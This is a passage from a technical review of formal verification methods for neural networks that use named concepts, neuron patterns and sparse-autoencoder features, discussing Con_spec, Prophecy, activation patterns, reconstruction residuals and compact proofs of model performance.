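- several boxes per class, each from images that share a pattern of neuron values (11 boxes for "truck" and 10 for "car").

### Why the properties hold only in small regions

The one-box-per-class regions contain violations even though the predicates hold on almost all the training images. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that "metallic" is stronger than "ears" whenever h₁ > h₂, and that the head outputs "truck" whenever h₁ + h₂ > 0.2. Two images of trucks have the activations (0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.7), so both satisfy metallic > ears. The smallest box around them lets h₁ range from 0.3 to 0.9 and h₂ from 0.1 to 0.7. This box contains (0.3, 0.7), which the head also classifies as a truck but where "ears"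 is stronger, because the box bounds each coordinate separately and doesn't preserve the relation h₁ > h₂. With 512 coordinates, many more such combinations are possible.

For every property, the second kind of box, built only from correctly classified images, gave smaller violations than the first. Mangal and colleagues attribute this to the network being more likely to respect the properties when it classifies correctly. That may be so, but the violations could not have been larger in any case. The correctly classified images are a subset of those used to build the first box, so the second box lies inside the first and its worst violation can't exceed the first's.

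The boxes from neuron patterns did better again. Different boxes satisfied different properties, which suggests that the network recognises trucks in more than one way. Three boxes, two for "truck" and one for "car", violated no property. But each of these contained only one valid input, with equal lower and upper bounds in all 512 coordinates, so a proof over such a box amounts to evaluating the predicates on one image.

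Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as proofs of robustness hold only close to a given image. They also applied the method to CLIP itself as a classifier, with boxes centred on the average vector of each class. Here the solver found a counterexample to every property, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation to each side. If the coordinates were normally distributed, each would fall in that range for about one image in five, so hardly any real image would lie in the range for all 512. The maximum violation was around 0.3 for these small boxes and around 6 for boxes of two standard deviations. (These are differences between cosines multiplied by the length of the vector, which is why they can exceed 2.)

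The counterexamples may come from a fault in the model, a badly chosen property or a box that is too large. Mangal and colleagues often attribute them to noise in the box. The solver returns an activation, not an image, so there is no direct way to tell whether the violation is spurious.

### What such a proof covers

When the solver finds a proof, the theorem is about the head. For every activation in the box, if the linear layer gives "truck" the highest score, the mapped activation is closer in angle to "metallic" than to "ears". This also holds for unseen images whose activations lie in the box.

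The proof doesn't identify which images have activations inside the box. Mangal and colleagues show that checking the whole network on a set of images is equivalent to checking the head on the activations those images produce. Using this result requires a region that is guaranteed to contain all these activations, and a box drawn around a sample is not. By a rough calculation, if a box comes from 190 images, a new image of the same kind has about a one in a hundred chance of falling outside the recorded range on any given coordinate, so it falls outside on about five of the 512 coordinates on average. Boxes from a few hundred images or fewer may therefore miss most new ones. A user can still run the encoder on a new image and check whether its activation is in the box, but evaluating the predicate itself is then just as easy.

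The affine map also has to be taken on trust. Mangal and colleagues show a photograph of a plane that CLIP classifies correctly and ResNet18 classifies as a ship. When they map ResNet18's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also labels it a ship. The same happens with a ship that ResNet18 classifies as a frog. They present both examples as evidence that the two spaces do not match exactly. As with a wrong label, an inaccurate map leaves the theorem true, but "metallic" in it may not match CLIP's concept of metallic, or a person's.

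### Successors to Con_spec

Overlapping teams have since published two further studies with concepts from CLIP. Neither extends the proofs to larger regions.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) apply the same strength predicates to the same classifier and data, but to find faults. For images that ResNet18 gets wrong and CLIP gets right, they give ResNet18's mapped activation to CLIP's classifier. They attribute the error to ResNet18's encoder if CLIP's classifier now gets the image wrong, and to ResNet18's head if it still gets it right. By this test, the encoder was responsible for about 90% of errors on adversarial images (images altered slightly to fool the network), but about 40% of ordinary misclassifications.

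The plane misclassified as a ship fits the definition of an encoder error, but Mangal and colleagues count it as an error in the map. Hu and colleagues assume in their diagnosis that the map is good, yet a wrong answer from the mapped activation doesn't by itself show whether the encoder or the map is at fault.

Hu and colleagues also use the predicates to monitor a network in operation. For each new image, they compute the predicates' truth values for all 324 ordered pairs of concepts and check whether these values look more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified images. This detects both ordinary errors and attacks with about 80% accuracy. The method could be useful in practice, but the result is statistical and gives no guarantee about any particular image.

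*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which concepts a prediction depends on. The method removes concepts from an image's activation and checks whether the prediction changes. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever other concepts are removed. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would do. For some images of ships, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction.

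With a vocabulary of 18 concepts, checking whether two of them are enough to preserve the prediction would require removing every possible subset of the other 16, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 cases. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring a concept never changes the prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, a prediction that survives the removal of all 16 also survives the removal of any subset of them, so the check takes only one run of the head. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it. In practice, removing one concept may also change the strength of others. Even if the assumption holds, the result covers a finite list of altered activations for one image, not a region that contains other images.

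*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does give a guarantee over a region. Prototype-based networks classify an image by how closely it resembles learned reference patterns, called prototypes. An explanation here is a set of conditions on the prototypes' activations that guarantees the same class for every activation vector meeting them. The method assumes that the difference between any two class scores is linear in these activations, so it relies on a linear last step, as Con_spec does. However, its predicates refer to prototypes, which a person has to look at and name.

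### Prophecy and preconditions on neurons

The neuron patterns behind the 11 truck boxes come from a method of 2019, which Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, have developed into a complete tool. It needs no concepts. The user supplies a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, such as "the network answers 5". Prophecy records the activations at a chosen layer and trains a decision tree to predict from them whether the property holds. Each path through the tree is a series of threshold tests on single neurons. If all the training inputs that follow a path have the same outcome, the path becomes a rule of the form

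σ(h) ⇒ the output has the property,

where σ is the conjunction of the tests.

So far the rule is only a conjecture from data. To prove it, Prophecy selects the rule with the most training examples behind it and draws two boxes around those examples, one for the pixels and one for the layer's activations. It then uses Marabou to check, for each other class, whether any input whose pixels and activations lie within these boxes gives that class a higher score. If some of these queries fail or run out of time, Prophecy fixes the activation to that of a single example and tries again. If that fails, it fixes the input too. The last attempt always succeeds, for the same reason as with Con_spec's one-image boxes.

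Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network for MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The rule is based on 4,332 training images and covers 78% of the 5s among the held-out images. But it applies to the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, one per digit. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other scores. All of these limits except the one for 9 are below 1,800, so the thresholds alone show that 5 outscores eight of the nine other digits.

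A rule for the digit 2 in the preceding hidden layer, which has 32 neurons, better shows the difficulty. The rule is a set of on-or-off conditions on neurons and is based on 917 images. Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

Prophecy is relevant here mainly for another use, which Gopinath and colleagues call compositional verification. To prove that every input satisfying A gives an output satisfying B, one finds a condition σ at a middle layer that implies B, then proves that A implies σ, which involves only the first part of the network. The condition h₁ − h₂ > 0.1 played the role of σ in the proof with two hidden neurons. Other proofs about B can reuse σ. Of these systems, Prophecy comes closest to using predicates for abstraction and not only for specification, though its conditions have no names. An earlier study by some of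 the same researchers replaced the output property with human-understandable features, which yields rules that link groups of neurons to named concepts.

Gopinath and colleagues also try using Prophecy to predict whether a large version of CLIP will classify a photograph of a car or truck correctly. A single layer of this model holds 263,168 numbers per image. Gopinath and colleagues tested the resulting rules but proved nothing about them. The best rule for predicting correct classifications was right on all the training images it covered, but on only 67% of the held-out images it covered. The published recall figures imply that the held-out set contained 100 correctly classified images and 49 others, so a rule that picked images at random would also have been right about 67% of the time. The held-out figures therefore do not support their view that these rules have potential.

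### Neural activation patterns

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for a pattern across all the hidden layers that most images of a class share. A neural activation pattern consists of a set of neurons that must be active (positive before the ReLU) and a set that must be inactive. To find one for the digit 1, the algorithm runs all the training images of 1s through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. A neuron goes in the active set if it is active for at least a fraction δ of the images, and in the inactive set if it is active for at most 1 − δ. Lowering δ adds more neurons to the sets, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images follow it.

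The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the pattern for the digit 1 in a network with 256 neurons per layer.

| δ | Images of 1s that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1. This result holds for the entire input space and covers 84% of the test images of 1s. Proofs of robustness around training images cover none of these test images, because two different images of the same digit are always further apart than the largest distance used in the yearly verification competition. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits for δ = 0.99, though this is false for δ = 1.

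The proof shows that the network answers "1" for every input that produces the pattern, whether or not the input looks like a digit. The evidence linking the pattern to real 1s is the count of test images. The suggestion that the pattern might serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 therefore goes too far if it means the digit that people write.

The results are weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. No neuron was active for every image of a class, or inactive for every image, so no pattern with δ = 1 exists. Geng and colleagues combined looser patterns with a limit on how far the image may change, and tested them on seven images for which the network was known not to be robust. With the strictest of these patterns and a limit ten times the usual one, Marabou verified three of the seven, each against a single wrong class. *AutoSpec* (2024) criticises the approach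 for depending on the network's architecture and having difficulty with larger models.

Many neurons in these patterns are unnecessary. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the most detailed pattern and removes one neuron at a time, restoring it if Marabou can no longer prove the result. This is refinement in reverse, from a fine abstraction to the coarsest that still allows the proof. On ACAS Xu, verified boxes around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing its unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%. For VGG-19, a much larger image network, the paper estimates which neurons matter, but formal verification remained impractical.

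### Searching for violations

Instead of proving a property, one can try to break it. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose doing this for rules such as

red ∧ octagonal ⇒ stop sign.

Dankworth and Schwalbe attach two linear concept probes to a hidden layer, one for "red" and one for "octagonal". To test the rule that a red and octagonal object is a stop sign, an attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes both probes detect their concepts while the network does not classify the image as a stop sign. Common attack methods follow gradients, which a true-or-false rule does not have, so they use fuzzy logic, where truth values range from 0 to 1. In one version, "and" becomes multiplication and "not a" becomes 1 − a. If the values for red, octagonal and stop sign are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the degree of violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.648,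 and the attack changes the image to try to increase this number.

The approach has some advantages over Con_spec. The probes can sit at different layers, which matters because a network may represent simple visual concepts in early layers and lose them in later ones. Concepts that come from language can also be imprecise, and Dankworth and Schwalbe doubt that CLIP's vectors separate a circle from an octagon well enough. However, each probe needs labelled examples. Another advantage is that the attack alters a real image, so a successful attack always yields an input that a person can look at. That person may still be unable to tell whether the network is illogical or the "red" probe responded to a grey sign.

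Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that every output that counts as a successful attack on such a rule also counts as a successful ordinary attack on the class "stop sign". They expect this to make the search more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining. Their position paper has no experiments, so both remain hypotheses, and having fewer outputs that count as success could equally well make the search harder. A failed attack does not prove that the network obeys the rule, since the search may have missed a violation.

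### Named predicates and proved regions

| System | Predicates | Supervision | Proved or tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con_spec (Mangal and colleagues) | Named: one concept stronger than another | No concept labels needed once someone lists the expected comparisons | Proved for all activations in small boxes, for the linear head only |
| Semantic heatmaps (Hu and colleagues) | Named: the same comparisons | As for Con_spec | Tested |
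| Concept explanations (Canizales and colleagues) | Named: concept kept or removed | No concept labels | Checked one image at a time, under a monotonicity assumption |
| Prophecy (Gopinath and colleagues) | Unnamed: thresholds on single neurons | Outputs or class labels | Some rules proved for all inputs in a box, others tested |
| Activation patterns (Geng and colleagues) | Unnamed: neurons active or inactive | Class labels | Proved for all inputs that follow the pattern, on small networks |
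| Property attacks (Dankworth and Schwalbe) | Named: linear probes | Labelled examples of each concept | Proposed as a search for violations, without experiments |

The proof that covers the most unseen images uses activation patterns, which are predicates without names, because they simplify the solver's work. When a pattern declares a neuron active, Geng and colleagues can replace its ReLU in Marabou's query with a linear equation, because its sign is known. Each neuron in the pattern therefore saves the solver a case split. A concept direction usually combines many neurons without fixing the sign of any one, so a predicate such as "metallic > ears" narrows the region without necessarily removing any cases. This difficulty did not arise with Con_spec, because ResNet18's head has no ReLUs, but Mangal and colleagues note that a head with non-linear layers would require a more powerful solver.

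## How much of an activation do the features leave out?

Con_spec and Prophecy evaluate their predicates on a network's own activations, so reconstruction plays no part in their proofs. It does matter once a verifier reasons about the latents in place of the activation. For an activation h with reconstruction ĥ,

h = ĥ + r,

where r is the residual. It is often large, and its size depends on the model, the layer, the dictionary and the number of latents active at once.

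### Measures of the residual

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. An autoencoder that returned h̄ for every input would score 100%, and a perfect one would score zero.

FVU is a ratio of squared lengths, but verification depends on the residual's length, because a residual of length ρ can change a score w · h by as much as ρ‖w‖. Halving the residual's root-mean-square length requires cutting FVU to a quarter. At an FVU of 10%, the residual's root-mean-square length is √0.10, or about 32%, times that of the centred activation h − h̄. At an FVU of 1%, it is still 10%.

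Definitions vary, and the choice affects the result. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) divides the variance of h − ĥ by the variance of h. Variance excludes any constant offset, so a reconstruction that was wrong by the same vector every time would get a perfect score. Dividing by the average of ‖h‖², without subtracting the mean, can be even more misleading. Suppose the mean activation has length 10, the deviations from it have a root-mean-square length of 1, and the residual has a root-mean-square length of 0.5. Then FVU is 25%, but the uncentred ratio is about 0.25%.

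Other measures concern the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher splices ĥ into the network in place of h, runs the later layers, and measures the loss, which for a language model is lower the more probability it gives to the correct next token. Let L be the original loss, L̂ the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. Then

increase in loss = L̂ − L,  loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L).

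If zeroing the activation raises the loss from 3 bits per token to 13, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2, the loss recovered is 98%. High values are easy to reach because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. In one set of results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with roughly 1,000 to 2,000 active latents recovered 98.2% to 99.7% of the loss. An autoencoder trained on a hundredth of the data recovered 99.5%, and the full run recovered 99.7%, so the measure barely distinguishes the two.

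### Published figures

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the output of an MLP block (the feed-forward part of a layer) from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers. With 32,768 latents per layer and 360 active per token across the whole model, the average FVU is 27.07%, so the residual is about 52% as long as the centred output.

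FVU is much higher than average in some layers. With exactly ten active latents per layer, it is 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last layer. At an FVU of 40%, the residual is 63% as long as the centred output. Sharing a pool of active latents across the layers lowers FVU in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

Larger dictionaries reduce the residual, but slowly. Zhuo and colleagues find that FVU is proportional to m^(−0.16), where m is the number of latents per layer, so doubling the dictionary reduces FVU by about 11%. They consider this rate similar to the one Gao and colleagues found for TopK autoencoders in 2024. If the trend continued far beyond the tested range of 8,192 to 32,768 latents, reaching an FVU of 10% would take about 500 times as many latents, and 1% about 900 million times as many. Such a long extrapolation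 deserves little weight, but it suggests that larger dictionaries alone will not remove the residual.

In the same experiments, a BatchTopK version had an FVU of 26.98% during training. The FVU rose to 29.04% with the fixed thresholds used afterwards, which turn the latents into half-spaces and so make them convenient predicates.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) plots FVU and the increase in loss for Gemma 3 dictionaries with up to about a million latents, at the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. (The residual stream is the running total to which every block adds its output, and is unrelated to the residual r.) FVU is roughly the same at all three places, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the loss more than replacing either of the other two. This is likely because later layers depend on the whole stream, while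 an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it.

A comparison of lengths can also give too favourable an impression. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the page for an autoencoder from the first Gemma Scope collection, gives an average length of 149 for the activations and 138 for their reconstructions, with about 80 latents active. The ratio of 0.92 sounds close. But the page also lists a relative reconstruction bias of 1.00, which implies that the residual is on average perpendicular to the reconstruction. By Pythagoras its length is then roughly √(149² − 138²) ≈ 56, or 38% of the activation's. (This treats average lengths as if they were root-mean-squares, so it is only an estimate.)

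How much the features leave out also depends on the text used to train the autoencoders. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains autoencoders on text from a single domain, and they explain about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's do on the same Gemma 2 models. A verifier whose input condition covers only such text could use autoencoders like these to leave out less of the activation.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) measures the average absolute difference in loss between a model and the same model with a reconstruction in place of an activation. The table lists its results with the others.

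| Model and place | Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, all MLP outputs, Cross-Layer TopK | 32,768 per layer | 360 in total | FVU 27.07% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, all MLP outputs, JumpReLU | 32,768 per layer | 452 in total | FVU 32.17% | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | about 16,000 | 80 | Average length 138 instead of 149 | Neuronpedia |
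| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 24,576 | 64 | Average loss gap 0.22 bits | Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 64 | Average loss gap 0.50 bits | Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal |

### What the residual contains

Two studies from 2024 indicate that the residual has structure and that the later layers are sensitive to at least some of it, so its length is not the only thing that matters. Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction harms a model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation can predict part of the residual.

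Two dictionaries with the same FVU can also lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for linear readouts, which are linear functions fitted to predict some quantity from an activation. A linear concept probe is a readout with a threshold. In an example of the kind used in the proof, one autoencoder reconstructs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and a second reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25. The predicate h₁ > 1.2 is false for both original activations and both of the second autoencoder's reconstructions, but it is true for the first autoencoder's reconstruction of (1, 0).

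To measure this kind of loss, Deshpande fits every readout twice, once to the original activations and once to the reconstructions, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). If the rows of X are n activations and y lists the target values, the fitted predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

and λ is the strength of the penalty. With X̂ for the reconstructions, the distortion for the target y is ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖². A decoder-preserving autoencoder adds an estimate of the average distortion, based on random targets, to the usual training loss.

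On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token, this reduced the average distortion by 10.6–11.4% in three runs without making reconstruction worse. Of the random targets, 67–69% clearly improved and 9–10% got clearly worse. On prompts where GPT-2 has to choose the correct name from two, it was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new reconstructions than with ordinary ones. Deshpande refits the readouts to the reconstructions, but the later layers of GPT-2 keep their old weights, so they may not be able to use a readout that still works after refitting.

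Someone verifying a network usually knows which concepts the specification mentions, and the method can favour a chosen family of readouts. On synthetic data, favouring a family cut the distortion for new members of that family by 25% without visibly worsening reconstruction. The GPT-2 runs did not use this option. Deshpande also derives a bound on the distortion for the favoured readouts, but it applies only to sampled activations, and a proof would need a bound for unsampled ones.

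### Replacement models and error nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer Anthropic language model with a cross-layer transcoder that reconstructs their outputs. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper, the replacement model with the largest transcoder has the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. A theorem about one model's next token would therefore be weak evidence about the other's.

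Researchers studying a particular prompt can add back what the features leave out. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes the full replacement model from a local one, which corrects each reconstruction by the error measured on that prompt. The local model reproduces the original MLP outputs exactly, but the errors would be different on another prompt, so for a verifier it is no better than Con_spec's boxes around a single image.

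Analyzing a local model produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the predicted token. The graph also has an error node for every layer and token position. Each error node represents a residual that no latent accounts for but that influences later nodes.

Zhuo and colleagues measure how much of the influence in such graphs passes through error nodes. Their completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the answer. It is 0.902. Their replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that comes all the way from the input tokens without passing through an error node. It is only 0.617, so about 38% of the influence on the answer starts in error nodes. The replacement score is lower because a path has many steps. If each of five steps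 keeps 90% of the influence, 59% is left at the end. Both scores were measured on 100 prompts chosen because the model predicts the next token correctly.

Even a replacement model with small errors may compute its answers differently from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a small Boolean model with a known computation. The transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output. A proof about outputs would still hold if someone had bounded the error, but predicates taken from the transcoder might not correspond to any step in the original network.

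### Average and worst-case error

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use their loss gap as a term in a theorem. Their certificate is an upper limit on a language model's expected loss on new text from the same source, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, here 95%:

expected loss ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + ηB + B√((P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N) + B√(ln(4/δ) / 2N).

R̂ is the measured loss of the spliced model when it can use only P of the m latents (the pool), and ε̂ is the measured loss gap. The mismatch rate η is the probability that an input activates a latent outside the pool, and N is the number of test sequences. B is the largest possible loss, which is finite because the model's predictions are mixed with a uniform guess. The quantity P log(em/P) is the "sparse semantic dimension" in the paper's title.

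For GPT-2 small and 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens, the terms are 7.35, 0.22, 0.23, 6.96 and about 0.09 bits, and the published total is 14.86. A uniform guess over the vocabulary has a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound is only narrowly non-vacuous. The margin is larger for Gemma-2B, where the bound is 13.60 bits and a uniform guess has a loss of 17.97.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a standard bound on the model's own measured loss would be tighter, but they justify theirs as an explanation of why the model generalizes. The explanation is not very convincing for GPT-2 small, because the pool contains 24,390 of the 24,576 latents and so is hardly sparse. The largest correction, 6.96 bits, is also an artefact of how they count possible pools. Choosing which 24,390 latents to keep is the same as choosing which 186 to leave out, and counting the choices that way reduces the term to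 about 1.5 bits.

The more serious difficulty for verification is that ε̂ is an average. For GPT-2 small, the loss gap on a single sequence can be as large as 15.6 bits, so an average of 0.22 bits could come from a gap of zero on 98.6% of sequences and the largest possible gap on the other 1.4%. The certificate would still be valid, since it concerns expected loss, but it can't establish that the network never does something, because a single exception would make that claim false.

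FVU has the same limitation. If the features reconstruct 99 activations in 100 perfectly and fail completely on the hundredth, which is of ordinary size, the FVU is about 1%. More generally, at most a fraction FVU/t² of activations can have a residual longer than t times the root-mean-square length of the centred activations. This limits the proportion of large residuals on similar data, but not the size of any one residual.

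A small loss gap isn't good evidence of accurate reconstruction. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fed the models random tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 bits for GPT-2 small and 0.14 for Gemma-2B. Their explanation is that the original and the spliced model could both only guess, so their predictions no longer differed much.

Some published averages also exclude the most difficult activations. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activations are more than 20 times as long as the average, nearly all of which are the first token of a sequence. McDougall and colleagues mask the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing dictionaries, but a verifier cannot leave out the first token, because every text has one and attention can carry information from it to later tokens.

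### Keeping the residual as an unknown

One response is to include the residual in the abstraction. The verifier considers every activation ĥ + r, where r is any vector in a set that contains the residuals of all permitted inputs. This is sound, but the set needs a worst-case bound, and errors may grow as they pass through later layers.

Allowing for the residual also makes the verification less precise. Suppose the centred activations have length 10 in a space of 1,000 dimensions and every residual has length 3.2, the typical value for an FVU of 10%. If the residual pointed in a random direction, it would usually change the score of a unit vector w by about 0.1. Without more information about its direction, the verifier has to allow for a change of up to 3.2 either way, and any proof with a smaller margin fails. Gurnee's result is a reason not to assume that the random case is typical.

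The finding of Engels and colleagues suggests a way to shrink the set. If a linear map predicts part of r from h, the set only has to cover the rest of r. But the verifier must then track h as well as the latents, which loses much of the simplification the autoencoder was meant to provide.

### Using features only to divide activations

The verifier can avoid the residual if it uses latents only to sort the true activations into groups, as in the proof with two hidden neurons. But this doesn't make the network any smaller, so the verifier still has to track thousands of numbers from layer to layer, and each latent only adds a constraint on them.

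Poor reconstruction can still leave the verifier without predicates it needs. If the distinction that a proof needs lies mostly in the residual, there may be no short list of latents that expresses it. A long list might work, like the 38 single-neuron thresholds in that proof, but long lists soon become impractical.

### Making the dictionary part of the network

The remaining option is to change the network so that its later layers receive ĥ. The verifier then analyses the network that is in use, so there is no residual to bound.

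In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) build such a network, called XNNTab. They train an ordinary network and then a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. Next they freeze both and retrain the output layer on the reconstructions. The encoder's weight matrix is M, and the decoder's is its transpose, Mᵀ. The decoder and the output layer W are both linear, so they merge into a single matrix W′ = WMᵀ, and the class scores are weighted sums of the latents.

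XNNTab was about as accurate as an ordinary network on two small datasets. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, XNNTab was right 82.3% of the time and the ordinary network 82.4%. On data about bank customers who might leave, XNNTab was right 86.1% of the time and the ordinary network 85.7%. The census network has 134 hidden neurons and 21 latents, about half the size of an ACAS Xu network. Existing verifiers could probably handle it, although Elhadri and colleagues don't attempt any proofs. Each latent is named after a rule about the inputs that strongly activate it, such as "capital gain above 22,587.5". But the inputs still pass through ordinary hidden layers before they reach the latents, so the rule describes the latent but doesn't define it.

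In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose a list of named concepts in advance, train one layer to predict them from labelled examples, and have the network compute its answer from that layer alone. The predicates then have names, as in a program. But someone has to supply the list and the labels, and the network may lose accuracy if the list omits something the task requires.

A permanent dictionary would probably hurt performance more in language models than it does in XNNTab. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's gap of 0.50 bits for Gemma-2B comes from a single layer. A loss increase that large would lower the typical probability of the correct token by 29%, and the owner would have to deploy the weaker model for the proof to apply. Further training can reduce the damage. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune some of their autoencoders to match both the original model's activations and its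 predictions, and Elhadri and colleagues retrain the output layer. Retraining all the later layers of a language model to work with reconstructions might recover more of the performance, but it would take much more computation.

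## What can be bounded for every input?

FVU and the loss gap are averages over sample text. Some methods instead give bounds that hold for every input in a given set, and the set differs between methods.

A guarantee over a continuous region covers infinitely many inputs, such as every image whose pixels all differ from a given photograph's by at most 0.01. Geng and colleagues' proofs about activation patterns are of this kind. A guarantee over a finite dataset, such as a count of the network's mistakes on 10,000 test images, covers only the inputs in that dataset. A guarantee with high probability relies on a random sample and has a small chance of being false because the sample was unrepresentative. For Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certificate, that chance is at most 5%.

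A sound abstraction needs a bound that holds for every permitted input, so checking a finite list of inputs is enough only if the list includes all of them.

### Bounding one latent over a region

The score of a latent is w · h + b, which is what one extra neuron would compute. A verifier can therefore bound the score over an input region by treating it as the only output of a network that ends at the layer producing h. If the upper bound is at most τ, the predicate "the latent exceeds τ" is false throughout the region. If the lower bound is above τ, the predicate is true throughout. Otherwise the abstraction has to allow both values. The later layers are left out, so bounding a latent in an early layer takes less computation than bounding one in a late layer.

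The crudest way to get the bounds is to compute a separate interval for each neuron. For example, the network of Elboher and colleagues has the two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron is between 0 and 1, so the intervals give an upper bound of 1.5 for a latent with the score h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. The true maximum is 0.5, because the two neurons are never both positive.

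Bound-propagation verifiers do better because they bound each neuron by a linear function of the input. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so the sum is at most 1 and the score is at most 0.5. With τ = 1, this proves the predicate false, which separate intervals could not do. Linear bounds are rarely exact, as they are here. They usually loosen with every layer and with the width of the region, and the verifier then has to split the problem into cases by the signs of individual neurons.

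In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan give some idea of the network sizes that such verifiers handle in 2026. They ran α,β-CROWN, which they describe as the state of the art, on four image networks. The smallest has 10,479 parameters, and the largest has about 273,000, judging by its published layer sizes. With a limit of 45 seconds per query, between 1% and 5% of the final robustness checks ran out of time. They did not measure the largest network the verifier could handle, and each experiment took many queries, so a single question about one latent could probably be answered on a larger network. But a language model with two billion parameters is more than 7,000 times the size of the largest network they used.

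Language models are also difficult because text is discrete. A model represents each token by a vector, its embedding. A small box around that vector contains infinitely many points, but usually no other token's embedding. A useful input region for text is a set of sentences, and the number of sentences grows exponentially with their length. For a very small model, a computer can still go through all of them.

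### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether knowing how a network works makes proofs about it shorter, using models of this size. The models are transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, trained on Max-of-K, the task of outputting the largest of K numbers. Here K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

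The theorems put a lower bound b on a model's accuracy over all inputs. Each proof consists of a computation C that calculates b from the model's weights, and a general argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in C. The shortest proofs can have C return zero without using the weights, which gives a valid but useless bound. A much longer proof has C run the model on all 16.8 million inputs and return the exact accuracy.

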